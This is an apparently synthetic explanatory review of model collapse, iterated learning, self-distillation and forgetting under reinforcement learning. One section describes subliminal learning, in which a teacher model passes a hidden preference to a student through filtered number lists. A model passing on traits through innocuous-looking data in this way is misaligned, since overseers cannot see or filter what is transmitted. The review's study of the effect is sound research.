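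To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already has the distribution P(h). The data it generates then have the distribution Σₕ P(d|h)P(h), which is P(d). The probability that the next learner chooses hypothesis h′ is

Σ_d P(h′|d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h′)P(h′) = P(h′).

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data sum to 1. Once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, they therefore continue to do so. A standard theorem on Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, shows that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, provided that it can move from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Informally, every generation uses the prior, but only the first learns from the original data.

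In a simple example, each learner chooses between two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It then passes on a single observation, which points to its own hypothesis 80% of the time. The next learner's posterior probability for A is 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, if the observation points to A, and 0.12/0.44, or 0.27, if it points to B. If each learner samples its hypothesis from the posterior, it chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.74 when its predecessor held A, and 0.39 when its predecessor held B. The long-run probability θ of holding A satisfies θ = 0.74θ + 0.39(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.6, the prior probability of A. If the first learner holds B, the probabilities of A in the next three generations are 0.39, 0.53 and 0.57.

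More reliable data slow convergence to the prior but do not prevent it. When observations are 99% reliable, the distance to the prior takes about 16 generations to halve, whereas at 80% it falls by about two-thirds each generation.

Any one chain keeps switching between A and B, and in a large set of chains about 60% hold A at any late time. Converging to the prior therefore differs from collapsing, because nothing disappears unless its prior probability was already almost zero.

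Similar chains of people have ended up reflecting the participants' own biases. Kalish and colleagues (2007) found this when people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another's answers. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts an experiment in which the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine rounds, the points lay around a rising line.

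### Learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis

The result depends on how learners choose from the posterior. Suppose each learner in the two-hypothesis chain picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability instead of drawing one at random. With a prior of 0.6 for A, an observation that points to B lowers the probability of A to 0.27. Learners therefore always follow the observation, the prior has no effect, and the probability that a learner picks A settles at 0.5. With a prior of 0.85, the probability of A is still 0.59 after an observation that points to B, so every learner picks A and B disappears after one generation. The prior starts to override the observation above 0.8, the point at which the two are equally strong.

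Griffiths and Kalish also allow for observations that are equally likely under both hypotheses. If half of the observations are of this kind, a learner that picks the more probable hypothesis relies on its prior half of the time. It moves from A to B with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the chain is in state A 0.6/0.7 = 86% of the time. The table gives the long-run probability of A for three priors.

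| Prior probability of A | Learner samples | Learner picks the likelier, all observations informative | Learner picks the likelier, half informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

A preference of only 0.51 can thus become a strong regularity across generations. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change in networks of speakers, draws the same contrast between the two learning rules. It also cites work by Navarro and colleagues, who found that stronger biases prevailed in chains whose learners had different biases.

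Trained networks can resemble either type of learner. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent in a neural network can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling suggests that networks with random starting weights are closer to samplers. The linear model covers both cases. The chain ends at zero if every generation starts from zero, but if each generation draws new starting weights from a standard normal distribution, the chain's weights converge to that distribution, whose peak is at zero.

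In experiments with small networks, a learning preference grew over generations. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on words such as "most" and "some". Nearly all such words in human languages are monotone. For example, if "some" is true of a group, it stays true when the group grows. Networks learn monotone meanings slightly more easily than others. In chains of 300 generations with ten networks each, monotone meanings emerged from random starting points.

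### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model of the same design. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, wanted to explain why this often improves accuracy on new data, although the second model receives no new information. They analysed kernel regression, which chooses the function f that minimises

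(1/K) Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)² + c R(f),

where K is the number of training examples, R(f) is a penalty on functions that the kernel treats as complicated, and c is the strength of the penalty. If G is the kernel matrix for the training inputs, divided by K, the predictions on those inputs are

f = G(G + cI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. For an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue d, this formula simply multiplies the corresponding part of the labels by d/(d + c). The next model uses the predictions f as its labels, so the same multiplication happens again. After t rounds with a fixed penalty, the part that remains is

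(d/(d + c))ᵗ.

With c = 0.1, each round keeps 91% of a component with eigenvalue 1 and 50% of one with eigenvalue 0.1. After five rounds, counting the fit to the original labels as the first, 62% of the stronger component remains but only 3% of the weaker one. If they began at equal size, the stronger is now 20 times as large. Early rounds mainly remove weak components, which helps if those are mostly noise, but later rounds also remove much of what the model should keep. Mobahi and colleagues therefore predict that a few rounds can reduce overfitting and that more lead to underfitting. Their experiments, including some with deep networks, were consistent with this.

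Keeping the penalty c fixed is a simplification. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix the training error allowed in each round and adjust c to match. As the labels shrink, the same error becomes a larger share of them, so c has to grow. In the example with two components of equal size, the first fit with c = 0.1 leaves a mean squared error of about 0.13. To keep this error, c must rise to about 0.48 in the second round and 4.4 in the third, after which 11% of the stronger component and 0.2% of the weaker remain. In the fourth round, the function that is zero everywhere already meets the error target, so the solution collapses to zero.

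The chain moves towards the zero function because the penalty acts like a prior under which that function is the most probable. Lost rare cases cannot explain the collapse, since the chain involves no sampling. If the training inputs stay the same, the drift occurs only when each model fits its labels imperfectly. With c = 0, the factor d/(d + c) is 1 and nothing changes. An implicit bias among exact solutions, like the one in the opening example, therefore causes drift only when the inputs change between generations.

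In the lazy regime, repeated early stopping should also remove the components with small eigenvalues first. These tend to vary rapidly, so repeated self-distillation should make a function smoother. This link to spectral bias is an inference from the kernel calculations, not an experimental result.

### Drift from finite samples

Under the sampling account, a model can lose a word without having any preference against it. Suppose one word in 1,000 in a text is "heron", and a model trains on a random sample of 1,000 words. The probability that the sample does not contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample will then never produce the word, so no later model can recover it. The convergence theorem does not apply to such a chain, because the chain can enter a state it never leaves. A learner whose prior gives unseen words some probability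 does not get stuck this way.

The best-known calculation concerns a chain of Gaussian models. Each one estimates a mean and a variance from numbers that the previous model generated, and Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that with a constant sample size the variance shrinks to zero while the mean can wander arbitrarily far from the truth. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, work out the case in which the mean is known and each model estimates the variance σ² from n numbers. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many chains never changes. But its expected squared error after T generations is

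[(1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1]σ⁴,

which grows without limit, while the probability that the estimated variance lies below any fixed positive level tends to 1. Both can be true because most chains shrink towards zero and a few grow enormously. With n = 100, a typical chain has lost about 63% of its variance after 100 generations and over 99% after 500.

If the models estimate the mean instead, with the variance fixed at 1, their estimates follow a random walk. The first model's error has variance 1/n, and each later model, trained on nₜ generated numbers, adds 1/nₜ. With a constant sample size, the total after T generations is T/n. If the sample size doubles each generation, the total never exceeds 2/n. Xu, He and Cheng prove that for unbiased estimates in a broad class of models, increasing the sample size slightly faster than in proportion to the number of generations is enough to stop the error from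 growing without limit.

If the estimates are biased, the sample size must grow faster, because biases in the same direction add up while random errors partly cancel. For example, if the bias in each generation is proportional to 1/√nₜ, the total bias stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than the square of the number of generations. A learner's preference can be a bias of this kind, so it can also speed up the collapse that the sampling account describes.

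Training on synthetic data can also improve a model by chance. In the chain that estimates a mean, the second model is closer to the truth than the first about 35% of the time when their samples are the same size. This probability approaches 50% as the synthetic sample grows, because the second model becomes nearly a copy of the first.

Learners who choose from a finite list of hypotheses need far less data, because the risk of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of observations. Chazelle and Wang proved that the sample size then needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of generations. Suppose the first learner in the two-hypothesis chain holds B, which has a prior of 0.4, and the goal is for every later learner to hold B with at least 95% probability. Chazelle and Wang's formula gives 52 observations for the first learner who has to infer the hypothesis, 128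 for the thousandth and 205 for the millionth.

### Both effects in one chain

Adding a prior to the Gaussian chain shows that the two accounts are compatible. Let each learner estimate a mean from n numbers with variance 1, and let its prior for the mean be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable mean is then n/(n + 1) times the sample average, so the chain follows

θₜ₊₁ = (n/(n + 1))(θₜ + eₜ),

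where θₜ is the current mean and eₜ is a random sampling error with variance 1/n. The factor n/(n + 1) pulls the mean towards zero, which is what the learner prefers, and eₜ makes it wander. With n = 100 and a true mean of 3, the average over many chains falls to about 1.1 after 100 generations. Without the prior, the average would stay at 3, but individual chains would typically be off by about 1.

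In the long run, the chain's mean keeps varying around zero, the prior's peak, with variance n/(2n + 1), or about half the prior's variance. Learners that sample from the posterior add further noise, which raises the variance to that of the prior.

A preference therefore moves different chains in the same direction, whereas sampling error alone scatters them. A single chain, or even the final distribution from many chains, may not be enough to distinguish the two effects. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used iterated learning to estimate GPT-4's priors without changing its weights. In one task, they gave it the results of ten coin flips and asked for the coin's probability of heads. They then simulated ten new flips with that probability and repeated the process for 12 rounds. Across 100 chains that started between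 0.3 and 0.7, the answers moved towards 0 and 1, as in similar experiments with people.

Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior. But a learner with no preference that always reported the proportion of heads would also drift to 0 or 1, because once ten flips came up identical, all later flips would be the same. Their lifespan task is better evidence. In each round, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted his lifespan, and the next age was a random number between 1 and that prediction. A learner that chose the lifespan under which the given age was most likely would predict a lifespan equal to that age, so its predictions would fall over the rounds. GPT-4's predictions instead converged to a distribution similar to people's.

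### When keeping real data prevents collapse

The chains so far discard all earlier data in each generation. If they keep it, the real data make up a shrinking share of the total, but the errors no longer accumulate in the same way. In the chain that estimates a mean, the t-th batch of n numbers is one of t batches in the average, so its sampling error adds 1/(t²n) to the variance instead of 1/n. The total variance stays below 1.65/n however long the chain runs, compared with 100/n after 100 generations if earlier data are discarded.

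Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended this to a wide class of models trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. Each generation adds n new examples to the existing training data. If n is at least on the order of some power of the logarithm of the number of generations, then with high probability the parameters stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the true ones. This bound does not grow with the number of generations, even as the share of real data goes to zero.

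The proof requires the log-probabilities to vary smoothly with the parameters and every small change in the parameters to have a noticeable effect on the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir also showed that, without such conditions, models can collapse even if the original data stay in the training set and maximum likelihood works well on real data. In one construction, for any chosen sample size, the first model is excellent and the second is poor with a fixed positive probability. In the other, a single family of models eventually collapses at every sample size, and larger samples may delay this arbitrarily little.

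Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. However, overparametrised networks violate one of these conditions, because some changes in their weights, such as the rescaling in the product network, have no effect on the distribution. Measuring errors in the function instead of the weights might avoid this problem, but the theorem does not cover that case.

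Keeping earlier data can also preserve the effects of a model's implicit bias. If the second model in the opening example trains on both the original example and the generated one, its weights end at (1, 2), as do those of every later model, so the chain no longer drifts to zero. But the first model predicted 4 for (2, 1) only because of its bias towards small weights. If the correct answer was 7, the training data now contains an error.

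In practice, models also train on the outputs of other developers' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network of arrows from each source of data to the models that train on it. A source is stable if it never changes, like a collection of natural data or a fixed model that has learned from such data. A model can collapse even if it learns from a stable source. In one example, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on its own outputs. The second model collapses, which causes the first to collapse too. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, they show that a model avoids collapse if every model that directly or indirectly influences it is itself influenced by a stable source.

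### Bias amplification in language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning to large language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argue that a model that learns repeatedly from its own outputs becomes nearly certain of a single hypothesis at a peak of its prior. If people or programs filter the data between generations, the model converges to a peak among the hypotheses that pass the filter. A hypothesis can be an explicit rule or a general tendency, such as writing long answers.

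This goes further than Griffiths and Kalish's result, because Ren and colleagues assume that every generation chooses its most likely hypothesis. They also assume that all generations have the same prior, that a model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that each generation passes on enough examples. The last assumption is awkward because, with many examples, the data outweigh the prior and each learner nearly copies its predecessor. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that too many examples slow the chain down. But the chain need not settle on one hypothesis if there are few examples, as the two-hypothesis chain with a prior of 0.6 shows.

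It is also uncertain whether language models choose their most likely hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish showed that learners who average their predictions over all hypotheses produce the same chain of data as learners who sample a single hypothesis. A language model that averaged this way and generated text using its ordinary probabilities would therefore converge to its prior and keep the prior's variety.

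The experiments support amplification more clearly than the exact end point. In one experiment, models including GPT-4 inferred which of five objects turned on a light and then produced examples for the next generation. Ren and colleagues planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. When the evidence for the true rule was weak, at five of the six strengths of bias tested, the models became almost certain that the screen did not turn on the light. When the evidence was strong, the bias grew less easily.

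In another experiment, models repeatedly invented acronyms from their own earlier examples. When 4 of the 20 initial acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose from 20% to about 94%. When 2 were common words, the share rose from 10% to 44%. Passing on only acronyms that were not common words kept the share between 22% and 50%, depending on the starting examples.

Filtering also helped preserve the original evidence. With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule in the light experiment explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples when the models just imitated one another. It explained 7.0 when the model checked its own rule against those examples in every generation, and 7.7 when an external program did the checking.

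Ren and colleagues also tested on-policy training, in which a model learns from outputs it has just produced. Llama-2-7B generated several answers to each question, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and training made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The answers grew much longer over successive rounds of training. This fits the theory, but language models often rank longer answers higher, so the growth may reflect the ranking model's bias as much as Llama's own. When Ren and colleagues prompted the ranking model to favour concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. Prompting more strongly for short answers made them much less helpful.

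Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, propose a way to distinguish iterated learning from a general loss of information. They measure how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. If repeated training merely loses information, this consistency should fall steadily. If the learners' preferences matter, it should rise at first, because regular language is easier to learn, and then fall, because nothing rewards the models for keeping different meanings distinct. Training could also cause an initial rise by removing noise from human text, so they repeat the test with artificial text that is completely regular from the start. Each generation begins from the same base model, as the convergence theorem requires, so changes pass between generations only through the data.

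## Experiments with models trained on their own or each other's outputs

When Guo and colleagues retrained language models on generated text for ten generations, the match between the meanings and structures of sentences first strengthened and then weakened, as iterated learning predicts. But this curve alone is not enough to determine whether the preference behind it came from the architecture, the starting weights or the update rule. Experiments with other kinds of generated training data have separated these sources more clearly.

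### Ten generations of language models

Guo and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion weights. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model then trained on them. Guo and colleagues calculated how strongly differences in who does what to whom correlated with differences in grammar across pairs of sentences. For example, two sentences that describe one person handing something to another and share the same grammatical structure differ little in either respect.

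With LLaMA-2, the correlation rose from 0.41 in the original human text to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In chains that began with artificial, completely regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Discarding a random 30% of the passages in each generation made no clear difference, with a final value of 0.33. But when a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose which 70% to keep, the correlation was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. It scored passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent and how well their meaning survived summarising.

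This filter has a large effect, which persisted when a model from a different family did the scoring. The evidence for the initial rise is weaker, because the rise was only 0.02 in the chains that began with regular text. Guo and colleagues interpret the similar final values, 0.31 and 0.33, as convergence to the models' prior. However, the chain that began with human text had not yet converged, since its value was still falling, from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations.

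The language also became more regular, with the share of regular forms among a set of English verbs rising from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, and basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7.

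A bias towards regular language would explain these losses, but so would the way the models generated text. Guo and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely, and excluded the least likely words. Rare forms would therefore decline even if the models had no bias against them. Temperature also affected when the correlation between meaning and structure peaked, which was in the fourth generation at 1.0 and the second at 0.5.

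Each generation started from the same base model, so any preference that acted repeatedly must have come from that model or its fine-tuning. Mistral gave nearly the same results as LLaMA-2, with a peak of 0.48, but this does not separate the possible sources because both models are transformers pretrained on large amounts of human text. A better test would compare models with the same architecture but different pretraining.

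### Restarting a chain or keeping its weights

If a chain continues from the previous generation's weights, changes can accumulate in the weights as well as in the text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) compared the two designs using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model first trained on the human-written biographies. Then, in each of five rounds, it received the first 30 tokens of each biography, wrote the rest, and trained on the result.

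The table shows the model's results after training on human text and after the fifth round. The gender gap is the difference in the model's accuracy at identifying professions between men's and women's biographies. SoFA is another measure of bias, where higher scores are worse, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Human text only | Restarted each round | Weights kept |
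|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 13.2 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| MMLU accuracy | 42.1% | 39.1% | 32.1% |

Restarting removed only about a quarter of the increase in the gender gap, so most of that increase must have passed through the text. Restarting also prevented most of the loss in general knowledge, which suggests that this loss accumulates mainly in the weights. The gender gap fluctuated, though; in the restarted chain it rose from 14.2 after the third round to 18.3 after the fourth.

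The result also depended on how the model generated the biographies. When Proskurina and colleagues instead showed it three complete examples and asked for a new biography, the final gap was 18.9 with restarts and 13.5 with the weights kept. By then, the model that kept its weights scored 24.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and had become less accurate at identifying professions, so its smaller gap is not good evidence that it had become fairer.

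Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the chain that kept its weights. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training data. Generated text is often more predictable than human text, so the improvement does not show that the model became better at predicting human language.

### Chains that leave the weights alone

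Zhu and Griffiths ran chains with GPT-4 that passed information only through prompts, so the chains involved no update rule. Any preference must come from the trained model and the way it generates answers. Their coin and lifespan experiments compared the chains' end points with human answers. A third experiment also tested whether the end point could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions.

GPT-4 was given the number of DNA fragments in which a gene was active, with and without a protein, and estimated the strength of the protein's effect and of other causes. The chains stabilised within seven or eight rounds. Zhu and Griffiths then used the final distribution of estimates as a prior and applied Bayes' rule to predict GPT-4's answers for other sets of fragments. For proteins that activate the gene, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual answers, compared with 0.85 for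 a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior thus contains some information about how GPT-4 answers, but in this task it improves little on the uniform prior.

The same method can produce a prior for questions that GPT-4 tends not to answer directly. For the arrival of superhuman AI, the final distribution had a median of 2042. This describes GPT-4's prior, and there were no independent answers to check it against.

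### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up another model's preference from outputs that appear unrelated to that preference. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for an animal such as owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists with a visible connection to the animal and trained a student on the rest. The student started as a copy of the original model, without the preference, and after training it named that animal as its favourite more often.

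Their explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Let J(x) hold the derivatives of the model's outputs for input x with respect to those weights. If the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T, its outputs for x change by about J(x)Δ_T. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error, moves by

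Δ_S = η Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ_T.

The inner product of the two movements is then

Δ_S·Δ_T = η Σₓ ‖J(x)Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's update Δ_T was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that rewards a preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss.

In the running example, suppose a teacher's weights start at (0, 0) and move to (1, 2) as it learns to predict 5 for the input (1, 2). A student trains only on the teacher's prediction of 1 for a different input, (1, 0). If the student also starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 0), and its prediction for (1, 2) rises from 0 to 1, towards the teacher's 5. If it starts at (3, 0), it still ends at (1, 0), but its prediction for (1, 2) falls from 3 to 1. In the second case, training mostly corrects for the difference between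 the student's and teacher's starting points, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

The argument covers only small changes and does not predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas a list of numbers is a sample from them. Still, it fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that preferences did not pass between models with independent starting weights.

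Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, investigated how the teacher's numbers pass its preference to the student. The numbers might reflect learned associations, as when a model with a preference for cats writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or they might reflect accidental connections between animals and numbers in that model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. This should weaken learned associations and create more accidental ones. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

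The researchers also found that students could inherit details of how the teacher had acquired its preference for an animal. Some teachers got the preference from a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. Their students developed a similar addition at the same layer, but students of teachers that had received a written instruction to love the animal did not.

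Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the teacher and student must share their initial weights. Their results support a role for accidental connections, but they did not directly test whether shared initial weights are necessary, because the teacher and student always had the same ones. Giving them different initial weights would have shown how much sharing them matters.

### How much must teacher and student share?

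Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student shared. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained several versions from different random initial weights or on different data. They had to retrain two Pythia models because the published versions, which should have had different initial weights, had the same ones.

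The students trained on lists of numbers, and the control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. A run counted as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of successful runs and, for those runs only, the median percentage-point increase in that probability over a matched control. "Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the collection of texts for OLMo.

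| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, successful runs | Pythia, median increase | OLMo, successful runs | OLMo, median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared initial weights helped preferences pass between models considerably in Pythia but not in OLMo, where shared training data helped slightly more. In both families, some preferences passed between models that shared neither. Pythia had 5,010 such transfers, whereas chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 590. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, although the effect is usually small without them.

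These results do not contradict the gradient argument, which gives a sufficient condition: the teacher and student must begin their final training from the same weights. Only the first row of the table meets this condition. Pythia models that share only their random initial weights can diverge throughout pretraining. Even so, the median increase in Pythia was over seven times as large for these pairs as for pairs that shared nothing, so some trace of the initial weights seems to survive.

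To find out what transmitted the preference, Tang and colleagues also counted how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with an independent draw from those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments with larger models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers greatly weakened the effect. The signal in Pythia is apparently simpler, which may make it easier for a different model to learn.

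Pretraining separately affected how well a model passed on a preference and how well it acquired one. Numbers from a teacher based on an early Pythia checkpoint, saved after 85,000 training steps, had more effect on students based on later checkpoints than on students based on the same one. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 stages of pretraining. They could account for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying one value for the teacher by one for the student and correcting for how close the stages were. The architecture and original random weights were the same at every stage, so these abilities must have developed through training. The choice of optimiser mattered less, since preferences also transferred with plain SGD when the learning rate was high enough.

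In other experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. This transferred preferences more reliably, and teachers and students based on the same model had no consistent advantage. The text contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities included them. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also removed 43 tokens for animal names, the effect fell sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none between a Pythia model with 160 million weights and one with 410 million. Much of the transfer between different models in this setting therefore came from fairly direct information about animals.

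Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights, and the largest effects in Pythia often required so much training on numbers that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. The size of the effect may be quite different in commercial models.

### Reinforcement learning and the nearest solution

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own latest answers, and the rewarded ones become more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. Either can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning a new task.

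Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new task lowered it substantially. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up objects. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

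Their explanation resembles the result for least squares, in which gradient descent finds the fitting solution nearest its starting point. Here the distance is between probabilities of answers instead of between weights. If p is the original model's distribution over answers and q the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].

It is zero if the distributions are the same, and large if q often gives answers that were rare under p.

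Suppose one samples from p and keeps only the correct answers. The result is a distribution p_C, which is p restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. If Z is the probability that p gives a correct answer, any q that is always correct satisfies

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_C) + log(1/Z).

The last term does not depend on q, and D(q‖p_C) is zero only when q = p_C. So p_C is the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 40% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Then p_C gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and its divergence from the model is 0.69. A teacher who always gives B is also always correct, but has a divergence of 2.30 from the model.

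Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct distribution that the model can represent. In their argument, training alternates between keeping the correct answers and returning to a distribution the model can represent. Training with small gradient steps can give a different result. If the example model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the exact gradient of the average reward raises A's score four times as fast as B's, because A is four times as common. At 99% accuracy, the model gives A about 96% of the time and B about 3%. It is still much closer to the original model than the teacher who always gives B, but its answers are less varied than before.

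To measure forgetting more precisely, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit. When they plotted forgetting of the clothing task against the KL divergence from the original network, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation. Changes in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

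Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels for the digits that were closest to the original network's own answers. Training a new network on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning worked about as well as reinforcement learning itself. In these experiments, therefore, the update rule mattered mainly because it affected which answers the network learned.

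### Closeness or fresh data?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they attribute this to on-policy data and doubt that KL divergence fully explains it. They tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When the largest Llama model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.5 points.

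Both papers also tested another explanation, suggested by a third group, that the way reinforcement learning weights good and bad answers prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting even when they trained only on the model's correct answers, and much more when they added wrong answers to supervised training. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a simpler algorithm without the usual weighting caused little forgetting, though the model learned less. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model also made little difference, except for Llama models that were learning to follow instructions.

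In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers gave a divergence of 48.4 and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 28.9 points. Fine-tuning on its own initial answers gave a smaller divergence, 39.3, but lowered accuracy more, by 34.6 points.

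The poor result from training on the model's own answers is surprising. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the original model and kept the correct ones, which amounts to sampling from p_C, the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Yet the model trained on these answers ended up much further from the original than the model trained with reinforcement learning, whose divergence was 4.1. It probably became too certain of the particular answers in its training set instead of learning the distribution they came from. Generating new answers before each pass through the data largely prevented forgetting, which fits this explanation.

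A calculation with simple distributions suggests that the benefit of on-policy training also depends on the original model. Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks. When the model started with one peak, which had to move or stretch to cover the new task, on-policy training lost slightly more old knowledge than supervised training did. When the model started with two peaks, on-policy training could move the second and leave the first almost unchanged. If the new task was far from both peaks, on-policy training also caused forgetting. Pretraining may therefore protect old abilities by giving a model something close to the new task that it can adapt.

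In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) kept ordinary supervised fine-tuning but changed the data. They started with an expert's answer to each question and showed it to the model they were going to train. The model rewrote the answer from a randomly chosen point, and an acceptance rule favoured versions the model would have been likely to write without seeing the expert's answer. Repeating this moves the answers towards p_C, even if the model would almost never have found a correct answer by itself.

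The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's percentage accuracy on chemistry questions and its average on five tests of earlier abilities. In on-policy self-distillation, the model learns from its own answers, guided by the probabilities a copy of it assigns after seeing the expert's answer.

| Training | Chemistry | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 |
| Expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| Expert answers rewritten once | 61.3 | 55.8 |
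| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Repeatedly resampled answers | 66.0 | 58.6 |

On difficult mathematics, a 3-billion-weight model reached 49.5% with resampled answers and 45.7% with standard reinforcement learning, and it retained earlier abilities similarly well with both. On medical questions, however, resampling was only 0.1 points better than rewriting each answer once, and 0.8 points worse than on-policy self-distillation. Resampling also needs a lot of computation. By Karan and colleagues' formula, the model must generate more than 100,000 tokens per training example for the longest answers.

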